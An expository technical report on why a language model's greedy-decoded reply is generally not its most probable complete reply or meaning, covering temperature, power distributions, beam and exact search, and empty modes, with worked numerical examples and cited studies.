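# Why the greedy-decoded reply is not the most probable reply of a language model

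## Three meanings of "the most likely reply"

A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a given text, including every possible reply to a request. "The most likely reply" can mean the greedy reply, the most probable complete text, or the most probable meaning, with the probabilities of all its wordings added together. The model produces the greedy reply when its randomness is switched off, by taking the most probable next word at every step. This reply is not, in general, the most probable complete text, though people often assume it is, and the most probable meaning can be one that neither text expresses.

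### How a model produces a reply

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) explain byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building a vocabulary of tokens. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes it a new token, and repeats. In their toy example, the string "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" once d stands for ab, and then "ede" once e stands for dc. After enough rounds, most common words are single tokens, while rarer ones still take several. The vocabulary then stays fixed. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) put its typical size at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens.

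Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials, so the results are positive and add up to 1. The model's own computation ends with these probabilities, which are called the next-token distribution. Choosing a token from the distribution is a separate step that needs its own rule, called a decoding method. For this reason, Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word." Under any decoding method, the chosen token is added to the text, the model computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats.

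The vocabulary includes an end token, and choosing it ends the reply. (Software usually sets a maximum length as well.) The end token distinguishes a complete reply from the beginning of a longer one. "I can't help" and "I can't help with that" are different replies, so the probability of the shorter one has to include the chance that the model stops after "help".

Write $x$ for the request and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of a reply, with the end token as the last of them. The probability of the whole reply, its sequence probability, is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

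$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly and doesn't assume that the tokens are independent, since each factor is conditioned on everything before it. If a model gives "No" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, then a full stop 0.8, then the end token 0.9, the reply "No." has a sequence probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. Without the last factor, the product is 0.40, the probability of all replies that begin with "No.", including those that continue. In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, because a product of several hundred such factors soon becomes too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) gives the rule in this logarithmic form.

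Scoring one given reply therefore takes little compute, but scoring every possible reply is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of 20 tokens. As long as the model is certain to reach the end token eventually, the sequence probabilities of all complete replies add up to 1. At least one most probable reply therefore exists, even if nobody can find it by listing them all.

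### The greedy reply, the most probable sequence and the most probable meaning

The greedy reply takes the top token at each step until the top token is the end token:

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{v \in V} \; p(v \mid \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1}, x), \qquad t = 1, 2, \dots$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary, and "arg max" means the item with the largest value, not the value itself. The formula selects one token at a time, each time taking the most probable token given those already selected. Baptista and colleagues stress that the procedure never goes back to change a token. This also makes it fast, since a reply of 100 tokens takes 100 such selections.

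The most probable sequence comes from a single contest among complete replies:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \; p(y \mid x)$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all replies that finish with the end token. Statisticians call the winner the mode of the distribution. The search for it goes by the name of MAP decoding, short for maximum a posteriori. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, trace the name to a way of viewing the model's distribution, as a posterior over outputs once the input is known. They class greedy decoding as an approximate form of MAP decoding, and approximate is the important word, because a token that loses its own contest may lead to far more probable tokens later on. None of this is in dispute among specialists. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, and Welleck (2026), in *Decoding Algorithms*, a set of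 university lecture slides, both state plainly that greedy decoding carries no guarantee of finding the best whole sequence.

Both definitions so far treat a reply as a string of tokens, so that changing a comma makes a new reply. Readers mostly care what a reply means. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, gave the standard way of moving from strings to meanings. They sort the possible replies into classes, each holding the replies that mean the same thing. For the sorting to work, "means the same as" has to be an equivalence relation: every reply means the same as itself, the relation runs in both directions, and if a first reply matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third. Each reply then belongs to exactly one meaning class $c$, and the probability of a meaning is the sum over its wordings:

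$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

In their illustration, the question is the capital of France, and a model gives "Paris" 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The meaning Paris has 0.9. Kuhn and colleagues wanted these sums in order to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer. The most probable meaning needs one further step, which is to pick the class with the largest sum:

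$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c} \; \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

A class can win this contest without containing the most probable sequence, if its probability lies scattered over many wordings.

Unlike the first two definitions, the third requires deciding which replies count as the same. Kuhn and colleagues use a strict test, under which two answers share a meaning only if each logically implies the other in the context of the question. For a harmful request, a much coarser sorting is often more useful. All refusals go into one class, whatever the reason or apology, and all replies that carry out the request go into another. Replies that fit neither, such as a question back to the user, need a class of their own. The result always depends on how the replies are sorted. If every wording forms its own class, the most probable meaning is just the most probable sequence, and if all replies share one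 class, there is nothing to compare.

### Sampling and temperature

Most chatbots sample their replies, drawing each token at random in proportion to its probability, so they are not designed to produce the most likely reply in any of these three senses. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart blindly at a line of length 1, divided into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities of the possible next tokens. A token with probability 0.45 may have the longest piece, but the dart still lands elsewhere 55% of the time.

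Drawing one token after another in this way is mathematically the same as drawing a complete reply from the distribution over all replies, as Welleck and colleagues point out. A reply with a sequence probability of 0.02 therefore turns up in 2% of runs on average, and a meaning class with a total probability of 0.7 turns up in 70%. However, choosing the most probable token at each step need not produce the most probable whole reply.

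Temperature is a setting, $T$, that changes the next-token distribution before the draw. It divides every logit $z_v$ by $T$ and then applies the softmax:

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v / T)}{\sum_{u \in V} \exp(z_u / T)} \;\propto\; p(v)^{1/T}$$

The right-hand form shows what happens to the probabilities: each goes to the power $1/T$, and then all of them are rescaled to add up to 1. Take three tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 1 they stay as they are. At 0.5 the model squares them and rescales, and they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At 2 it takes square roots instead, and the result is much flatter, about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top token's share approaches 1 and sampling turns into greedy decoding. (At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software just takes the top token.)

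People tend to confuse the reply produced at temperature zero with the most probable complete reply. A temperature of zero removes chance from the choice of each token, but it acts on one next-token distribution at a time. The procedure never compares two complete replies, so it yields only the greedy reply. It also doesn't ensure that the same request always gets the same text. Hydari and Iqbal list several things that can shift the token probabilities slightly from run to run on a commercial service, including which other requests the computer is processing in the same batch. A slight shift is enough to change the reply when the two leading tokens are almost tied.

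How closely greedy replies match what users see varies widely. Aboulalaâ reports that in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature to 1.0 for programmers who use their models, and that several leading models now reject any other sampling settings. Conversational systems also commonly cut off the least probable tokens before sampling, which changes the distribution. Greedy decoding is still common, and Welleck and colleagues cite Google's technical report on its Gemini models as an example. Sequence probabilities in the definitions above and in the rest of this report are those at a temperature of 1 with no tokens cut off.

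### How improbable a long reply is

The most likely reply can have a very low probability. Suppose a reply has 100 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 0.95, given the tokens before it. The model is confident at every step, but the whole reply has a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so sampling would produce this exact text about six times in a thousand. At 0.99 per token, the probability is 0.37. A reply of 1,000 tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice sampling will never produce it twice. It could still be the most probable reply, because every other reply may be even less probable.

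When each single reply has so little probability, the most probable reply can fall outside the most probable group of replies. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) illustrates this with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Over 20 flips, the most probable sequence is all heads, with a probability of about 0.08%. That is about 160 times the probability of any particular sequence with 14 heads and 6 tails. But there are 38,760 sequences with 14 heads and 6 tails, and the probability of getting 13, 14 or 15 heads is over 53%.

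The same problem matters more when the request is harmful. A model can be more likely to refuse than to comply even though its single most likely reply complies. The reverse can also happen, and in either case the greedy reply may refuse or comply.

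## Why the top token at each step can miss the most probable sequence

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence because a token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that continue with it. An opening token may be the most probable because many replies start with it, even though each of those replies is less probable than a single reply that starts with a different token.

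### Next-token probabilities are sums

Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.6 as the first token of its reply to a harmful request. That 0.6 is the sum of the probabilities of all complete replies that begin with "I", including "I can't help with that", "I can help with that" and thousands of others, so each of these replies can have a probability far below 0.6.

The same is true in the middle of a reply. Write $h$ for the tokens chosen so far and $S(h)$ for the set of complete replies that begin with them. The probability of a next token $v$ is then

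$$p(v \mid h, x) = \frac{\sum_{y \in S(hv)} p(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y \in S(h)} p(y \mid x)}$$

This is just the definition of conditional probability, applied to a model that is certain to end its replies eventually. The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so taking the top token means taking the opening with the largest total. A procedure that always reached the most probable sequence would have to compare the best single reply behind each token instead:

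$$v_{\text{greedy}} = \arg\max_{v} \sum_{y \in S(hv)} p(y \mid x), \qquad v_{\text{mode}} = \arg\max_{v} \; \max_{y \in S(hv)} p(y \mid x)$$

At each step, the model's output gives the total probability of all replies that continue with each possible next token, up to a shared denominator. It doesn't give the probability of the most likely single reply that continues with each token, and no known shortcut finds this for every model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) shows that finding the most likely reply is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method solves all such problems in a reasonable time, and computer scientists doubt that one exists. This doesn't establish how hard the search is for ordinary requests, and exact search is sometimes feasible, as the next section explains.

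### A two-step example

Suppose a model has only two possible first tokens, A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the reply always ends after the second token. After A, the model gives three tokens equal probability, while after B it gives one token most of the probability.

| First token | Second token | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.6) | C (1/3) | 0.20 |
| A (0.6) | D (1/3) | 0.20 |
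| A (0.6) | E (1/3) | 0.20 |
| B (0.4) | F (0.9) | 0.36 |
| B (0.4) | G (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding picks A, because 0.6 is more than 0.4, and then has to break a three-way tie. Whichever token it picks next, the sequence has probability 0.20. The most probable sequence is BF, at 0.36, which is 1.8 times as probable. A is the more probable first token, but the 60% of sampled replies that begin with A are split equally among three different replies.

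Greedy decoding can also go wrong after the first token. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the greedy sequence is A, B, C and the end token, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.048. A more probable sequence also starts with A but then takes C, which is less probable than B at that step. Choosing C changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, and this more than makes up for C's lower probability.

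Machine translation researchers knew about this problem well before chatbots. *Noisy Parallel Approximate Decoding for Conditional Recurrent Language Model* (2016) compares it to garden-path sentences, in which the most likely reading of the first few words turns out to be wrong. In "The old man the boat", for example, "man" is the verb. A human reader can go back and start again, but greedy decoding never changes a token it has already chosen.

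The factor of 1.8 comes from the choice of three continuations. If A has $N$ equally probable continuations instead, each is worth $0.6/N$, and the most probable sequence beats the greedy reply by a factor of

$$\frac{0.36}{0.6/N} = 0.6N$$

With 30 continuations the factor is 18, and with 1,000 it is 600. The factor has no upper limit, even though the first-token probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. An ordinary model can have a large $N$, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with length. If A leads to 20 further steps with two equally good tokens at each, about a million complete replies begin with A, and BF is over 600,000 times as probable as any of them. More generally, *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (2022) calls a model "greedy adversarial" if locally best choices miss the most probable sequence, and notes that greedy decoding can then fall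 arbitrarily far short of that sequence.

These examples show how large the gap can be, but not how large it usually is. Real models don't spread their probability this evenly, and a likely opening often has a very likely continuation.

### When the greedy reply is certainly the most probable

We can sometimes prove that the greedy reply is the most probable sequence without looking at any other reply. The simplest case is when the greedy reply has a probability above one half, because all other replies together then have a probability below one half.

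If any reply has a probability above one half, greedy decoding will find it. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' next-token probabilities, none of which is greater than 1, so it can't exceed any of them. Every token in such a reply must therefore have a next-token probability above one half, which makes it the top token at its step.

This guarantee disappears when the most probable reply has a probability below one half. Suppose B has a probability of 0.49 and always leads to the same reply, while A has a probability of 0.51 and leads to two replies with a probability of 0.255 each. Greedy decoding takes A and misses a reply that is nearly twice as probable. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, a theoretical study of models that learn from their own probabilities, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that there are models whose unique most probable sequence has a probability of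 at most one half and for which greedy decoding fails. They also describe this threshold as identifying precisely when greedy decoding fails, which is too strong, because greedy decoding can still succeed below one half. For example, if a model has just three one-token replies, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, greedy decoding returns the most probable one.

Long replies rarely pass the one-half test. Fu and colleagues point out that if the top token never has a probability above $\alpha$, a sequence of $H$ tokens has a probability of at most $\alpha^H$. For a 10-token reply to stay above one half, the geometric mean of its token probabilities must be above about 0.933. The threshold rises to about 0.993 for 100 tokens and 0.9993 for 1,000.

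A sharper test uses the second-best token at each step. Call the greedy reply $\hat{y}$, let $P_{t-1}$ be the product of the probabilities of its first $t-1$ tokens (so $P_0 = 1$), and let $s_t$ be the probability of the second-best token at step $t$. Any other complete reply must leave the greedy path at some step. It can't simply be longer, because nothing follows the end token, and it can't simply be shorter, because it needs an end token of its own. If it leaves at step $t$, it shares the first $t-1$ tokens with the greedy reply, and its next token has a probability of at most $s_t$. All its later factors are at most 1. Its probability is therefore at most $P_{t-1} s_t$, and the greedy reply is certainly a most probable sequence if

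$$p(\hat{y} \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_{t} \; P_{t-1}\, s_t$$

If the two sides are equal, another reply may be as probable as the greedy one, but none can be more probable. The test takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed both probabilities at every step.

In the previous section, the reply "No." had a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the second-best tokens at its three steps have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05, a reply that first differs from "No." at the first step has a probability of at most 0.3. The limit is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for a reply that first differs at the second step and 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02 for one that first differs at the third. All three limits are below 0.36, so "No." is the most probable sequence even though it fails the one-half test.

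In the two-step example the test fails, as it should. A reply that differs from the greedy reply at the first step could have a probability of up to 0.4, and the greedy reply has only 0.20. The bound still shows that no reply can be more than twice as probable as the greedy one (the most probable reply is actually 1.8 times as probable). A reply that first differs at the second step can have a probability of at most 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20, so only replies that begin with B could be more probable than the greedy reply.

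The greedy reply can fail the test and still be the most probable reply. If B's 0.4 were split equally among ten continuations, the bound would still be 0.4, but the greedy reply would be the most probable.

Dividing both sides of the test by $P_{t-1}$ shows that, at every step, the whole remainder of the greedy reply must be at least as probable as the second-best next token. This condition is hard for a long reply to meet at the early steps. If the previous section's reply of 100 tokens at 0.95 each, with a total probability of about 0.006, is a greedy reply, the second-best first token would have to be below about 0.6%. The other first tokens share 5%, and one of them will usually have more than 0.6%. For most long replies, then, the test can't determine whether the greedy reply is the most probable one.

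### Temperature and the power distribution

As the previous section showed, a temperature of $1/\alpha$ applies the power $\alpha$ to next-token probabilities. Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that this does not apply the same power to the probabilities of complete replies, and they call the belief that it does a common misconception. Lowering the temperature therefore does not necessarily move sampling gradually towards the most probable sequence.

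The distribution that does favour the most probable complete replies is the power distribution. It raises the probability of every complete reply to the power $\alpha$ and then rescales once, over all replies:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

Temperature rescales at every step instead, and this changes the outcome. Karan and Du compare the weight that each method gives to a next token $v$:

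$$\text{power distribution:} \;\; \sum_{y \in S(hv)} p(y \mid x)^\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{temperature } 1/\alpha\text{:} \;\; \Big( \sum_{y \in S(hv)} p(y \mid x) \Big)^{\alpha}$$

To weight a next token, the power distribution raises the probability of each reply that continues from it to a power, then adds the results. Temperature adds the probabilities first and raises the sum to the power. If the power is two, many small probabilities give a much smaller total when they are squared before being added. The power distribution therefore gives less weight to a token whose probability is spread over many replies than to an equally probable token whose probability is concentrated in a few. Temperature gives both tokens the same weight, because the sum doesn't depend on how the probability is spread.

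In the two-step example, the power distribution with a power of 2 gives A a weight of 3 × 0.20² = 0.12 and B a weight of 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.1312. After rescaling, B has a probability of about 0.52, which makes it more likely than A. The corresponding temperature of 1/2 gives A a weight of 0.6² = 0.36 and B a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, so after rescaling A's probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.69.

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives a second example in which the first tokens also have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The more probable token leads to a reply with probability 0.54, and the other leads to two replies with probability 0.20 each. The greedy reply passes the one-half test, so it is the most probable sequence. A temperature of 1/2 gives the less probable token 0.308, as in the first example, because the calculation uses only 0.6 and 0.4. The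 power distribution gives it 0.213, compared with 0.52 for B in the first example.

As the power grows, the two methods move further apart. The table follows BF, the most probable sequence in the two-step example.

| Power | Temperature | Probability of BF under the power distribution | Probability of BF under temperature sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
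| 4 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Lowering the temperature makes BF, the most probable sequence in this example, steadily rarer. At first BF is still the most frequent reply, but below a temperature of about 0.37 each of the three replies that begin with A is more frequent. In the limit of zero temperature, sampling becomes greedy decoding and BF never appears. By contrast, the power distribution concentrates on the most likely completion as the power grows, as Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) note in *Reasoning with Sampling*, which builds on Karan and Du's paper.

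A small increase in the power isn't always enough to change the favourite. Karan and Du work out the condition for a simplified case, in which one token leads to a single reply with probability $\varepsilon$ and a more probable rival spreads a total of $\varepsilon'$ evenly over $N$ replies. The power distribution prefers the first token if

$$\varepsilon > \frac{\varepsilon'}{N^{\,1 - 1/\alpha}}$$

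With 0.6 spread over three replies and a power of 2, the right-hand side is about 0.35, so BF's 0.36 is just enough to make B more likely than A under the power distribution. At a power of 1.5, the right-hand side is about 0.42, so A is still more likely.

Zhou and colleagues use the same kind of construction to show that sampling from the power distribution and sampling at low temperature can disagree almost completely, even on replies of two tokens. Suppose one opening leads to a single reply, and the other is ten times as probable but its probability is spread evenly over 10,000 replies. Sampling from the power distribution with a power of 2 produces the first opening 99% of the time, while sampling at a temperature of 1/2 produces the second 99% of the time.

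Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) had already drawn this distinction in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*. They called the usual temperature "myopic" and proposed training models to imitate a version that applies to whole texts. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that raising the temperature always makes a single distribution more uncertain, but they warn that this may not hold for a language model that produces one token after another. They also point out that temperature never changes how the tokens in a distribution rank by probability. The greedy path is therefore the same at every temperature, and no setting can make B the top first token in the two-step example.

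Temperature remains the usual choice because it is easy to apply. Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require computing the sum in its denominator, which runs over every possible reply. The distribution's next-token probabilities are no easier to compute, since they depend on all the continuations of each token. Experiments with the power distribution therefore use approximate samplers.

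### Near-ties and rounding errors

When two tokens are almost tied, the greedy reply can change from run to run because computers round numbers. The last digits of a sum of many rounded numbers depend on the order of addition, which can change with the number of other requests in the same batch.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, fed fixed texts to a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. At all 62, the logits of the two leading tokens differed by less than 0.05, so the top token was at most about 5% more probable than the second. Such near-ties made up 4.3% of all positions. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing, which rules out ordinary variation between runs as the cause.

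The number format has a large effect. In a further comparison on the same model, the researchers found 45 changes with the 16-bit format float16 and 320 with bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format. They found none with 32-bit numbers, which take roughly twice the memory and computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a similar benefit from 32-bit numbers across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. It also reports that the gap between the top two tokens is often very small in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer.

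A change at a fraction of a percent of positions can still affect many replies, because every later token depends on the ones before it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of answers to a set of school mathematics problems differed somewhere between a batch of one and a batch of 32, before they tried to reduce the problem by further training. Their training experiments used very small models, so the figure may not apply to large ones. Since these changes happen only at near-ties, a program can also recheck just those steps. *MarginGate* (2026) describes a system that recomputes a step in a fixed order whenever the gap between the top two tokens is small. On Llama-3.1-8B, rechecking 18.56% of the steps was enough to make the replies the same every time.

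Two tokens that are almost tied can lead to replies with very different sequence probabilities. If A had 0.501 and B had 0.499 in the two-step example, with the same continuations as before, a rounding error could determine whether greedy decoding returns a reply with probability 0.167 or one with probability 0.449. The second is the most probable sequence, so greedy decoding would find it in some batches and miss it in others. With more precise arithmetic, greedy decoding would always select A and miss the most probable sequence.

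## Searching for the most probable sequence, and what it turns out to be

When the quick tests in the previous section fail, the only way to learn whether a greedy reply is the most probable sequence is to search for a more probable one. Researchers have completed such searches for several translation models and small language models. In one study, greedy decoding missed the most probable sequence for almost three quarters of the inputs. For more than half of the inputs, the most probable sequence was empty.

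### Beam search

Beam search is the usual way to look further than greedy decoding does. It keeps several partial replies at a time instead of one, and their number is the beam size, $n$. Each round has four steps in the version that Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) give in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*:

1. Extend every unfinished reply in the beam by every token in the vocabulary, and multiply its probability by that of the new token.
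2. Leave replies that already have an end token as they are.
3. Keep the $n$ most probable candidates and drop the rest.
4. Stop if the most probable candidate is complete. Otherwise start another round.

Beam search with a beam size of 1 is greedy decoding. A beam size of 2 is enough to find the most probable reply in the two-step example of the previous section. The search keeps both A (0.6) and B (0.4) after the first round, so in the second round it finds BF, which has a probability of 0.36, compared with 0.20 for each reply that begins with A.

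Beam search can still miss the most probable sequence, and it can even return a less probable one than greedy decoding does. Suppose the first token A has a probability of 0.51 and leads to three two-token replies with a probability of 0.17 each. The first token B has a probability of 0.49 and leads to BF and BG, with 0.245 each. Beam search with a width of 2 then keeps BF and BG and drops everything that begins with A. If BF and BG each split evenly into ten longer replies, beam search returns a reply with a probability of 0.0245, while greedy decoding returns one with 0.17.

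### Exact search

Stahlberg and Byrne also describe a search that is certain to have found the most probable sequence when it finishes. It relies on the fact that a reply can't be more probable than any of its openings:

1. Run beam search and write down the probability of its result, $\gamma$. The most probable sequence has at least this probability.
2. Starting from the empty text, follow one branch at a time, token by token, and try the end token first at every step.
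3. When the probability of a partial reply falls below $\gamma$, abandon the branch.
4. On reaching an end token with a probability above $\gamma$, store that reply and raise $\gamma$ to its probability.
5. When no branches are left, the stored reply is the most probable sequence.

Computer scientists call this depth-first search with pruning. In the two-step example, suppose the search starts from a greedy reply of probability 0.20. It enters A and finds nothing better. It then enters B, finds BF, raises $\gamma$ to 0.36 and abandons BG.

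The value of $\gamma$ also limits how much work the search has to do. A reply has only one opening of each length, so the probabilities of all openings of the same length add up to at most 1. At most $1/\gamma$ of them can therefore have a probability of $\gamma$ or more. If $\gamma$ is 0.001, the search has to extend at most 1,000 openings of each length, however large the vocabulary is. If the best known reply has a probability of 5 × 10⁻²³, like the 1,000-token reply in the first section, the limit is 2 × 10²² openings, which is too high to be useful. Exact search is therefore practical mainly when some reply is fairly probable, and for many inputs the empty reply is probable enough.

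Memory is another obstacle for larger models, because the search sometimes goes hundreds of tokens deep and a model normally stores intermediate results for every token so far. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, avoided most of this storage by keeping only the newest token's results at each step and rebuilding the rest if the search returned to try a second branch. This let them run exact search on models with 7 billion parameters on a single graphics processor.

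### How hard the search can be

Finding the most probable sequence is NP-hard in the worst case. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) studied this problem for simple recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind current language models. They asked whether a given network assigns any text a probability above a given threshold.

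No algorithm can find the most probable text for every network. The proof constructs a network that simulates a given computer program while generating text. Every text has a probability below 0.12 if the program runs forever, but some text has a probability of at least 0.25 if it stops. A method that always found the most probable text would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, which a classic theorem of computer science shows is impossible.

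The networks in this proof may go on producing text forever. For a network that is certain to end its texts eventually, Chen and colleagues give a procedure that lists all possible texts and adds up their probabilities. If a text's probability exceeds the threshold, the answer is yes. Once the texts not yet listed have less total probability than the threshold, none of them can exceed it, and the answer is no. The procedure always finishes, but it may take extremely long, because no computable function of the network's size bounds the length of its most probable text.

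If the sequence's length is limited to a polynomial in the network's size, finding the most probable sequence becomes NP-complete. No fast method can get arbitrarily close to the highest probability either, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

Chen and colleagues prove their results only for this simple kind of network, though they expect similar results for more complicated ones. Their results also concern the worst case over all possible networks, but on a trained translation model, Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search finished for all 2,169 sentences.

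### What exact search found

Those sentences came from English news, and the model, a small transformer, translated them into German. Stahlberg and Byrne scored the translations with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation.

| Method | BLEU | Missed the mode | Missed the mode when it wasn't empty | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | about 45% | 0% |
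| Beam size 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | about 12% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 51.8% |

The fourth column follows from the others. Greedy decoding never gave an empty output, so it missed the mode for the 51.8% of sentences whose mode was empty. It missed the mode for a further 21.8% of sentences, about 45% of those with a non-empty mode, so empty modes account for only some of the misses.

A beam size of 100 took ten times as long as a beam size of 10 and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. The translations also got worse as the beam grew, becoming too short and scoring lower on BLEU. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that quality peaks at a beam size of 10 for an English–German transformer. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the usual methods gave good translations only because they made enough search errors, which they considered highly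 unsatisfactory.

Empty modes were most common for long sentences, and almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens had one. When Stahlberg and Byrne required the translation to be more than a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the new modes were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. They concluded that the model's probabilities favour short texts in general, and that the empty text is the extreme case.

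Yoshida and colleagues repeated the experiment with MarianMT, a Chinese–English translation model, and then with four language models. One was a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which they trained to write the last sentence of a short story. The others were LLaMA-7B and two models that other researchers had made by training it further, Alpaca (to follow instructions) and Guanaco (to chat). Yoshida's team gave these three the same 1,000 instructions.

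| Model | Task | Inputs with an empty mode | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base size | Translation | 51.8% | Stahlberg and Byrne |
| Transformer, larger size | Translation | 25.8% | Stahlberg and Byrne |
| MarianMT | Translation | 57.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | Ending a story | 28.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| LLaMA-7B | Instructions | 70.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |
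| Alpaca | Instructions | 16% | Yoshida and colleagues |
| Guanaco | Instructions | 7.7% | Yoshida and colleagues |

(MarianMT's 57.7% matches the miss rate for beam search in the first table only by coincidence.)

The low rates for Alpaca and Guanaco make sense, because every example in their further training contained a full reply. But the non-empty modes weren't always useful. For 46 of the 1,000 prompts, Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output". Guanaco's mode was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. The language models in this study are small and old by current standards, so these rates may not hold for newer ones.

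The empty reply can be the most probable sequence even though sampling would hardly ever produce it. For a typical prompt, LLaMA-7B gave it a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 9,000, and Guanaco gave it about one in 400,000.

### Why the most probable sequence can be useless

Yoshida and colleagues argue that a model can have a degenerate mode without having learned anything wrongly. Suppose the training data contain $N$ good texts, all equally frequent, and that a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples are bad ones, drawn evenly from $M$ bad texts. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives each good text a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad text $\varepsilon/M$. A bad text is the mode if

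$$\frac{\varepsilon}{M} > \frac{1-\varepsilon}{N}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \varepsilon > \frac{1}{1 + N/M}$$

If there are 10 bad texts and 20 good ones, which might be the possible translations of a very simple sentence, the mode is a good text as long as fewer than one third of the examples are bad. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ good texts, which might be the possible abstracts for a scientific paper, and the same 10 bad ones, the mode is good only if bad examples make up less than 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data. If one example in a trillion were bad, the mode would be a bad text, far more probable than any good text, but sampling would produce a bad text only once in a trillion runs.

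Far less variety among the other replies is enough to make a single bad text, such as the empty reply, the most probable one. If the empty reply has a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, as it typically did for LLaMA-7B, it becomes the most probable reply once the remaining probability is spread evenly over more than about 9,000 others. Fourteen independent choices between two equally probable words give 16,384 versions.

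This account explains why MarianMT's mode was empty more often for longer source sentences, even though the model gave the empty translation a lower probability for them. The probability of any single good translation falls roughly exponentially as the sentence grows, since each further word multiplies the possibilities, while the probability of the empty translation fell much more slowly. The account also fits the prompts for which LLaMA's mode wasn't empty, most of which asked for a fact with a single answer. It is also consistent with earlier work on translation by Ott and colleagues, which Yoshida and colleagues cite. In that work, adding training examples whose "translation" was just a copy of the source led to more degenerate outputs from search.

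But bad training data can't be the whole explanation. The stories used to train the GPT-2 model were much cleaner than translation data, and the model still assigned the empty ending a probability of four or five in ten thousand. Yoshida and colleagues call this a definite error of the model, probably left over from GPT-2's original training.

Noise can also make the mode better than a typical sample. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a perfect model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. A sampled story has ten mistakes on average, and the chance that it has none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ (their paper mistakenly gives 10⁻¹⁰⁰). But the mode has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Similarly, the most probable sequence of 100 flips of the biased coin from the first section is all heads.

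### The dispute over the mode

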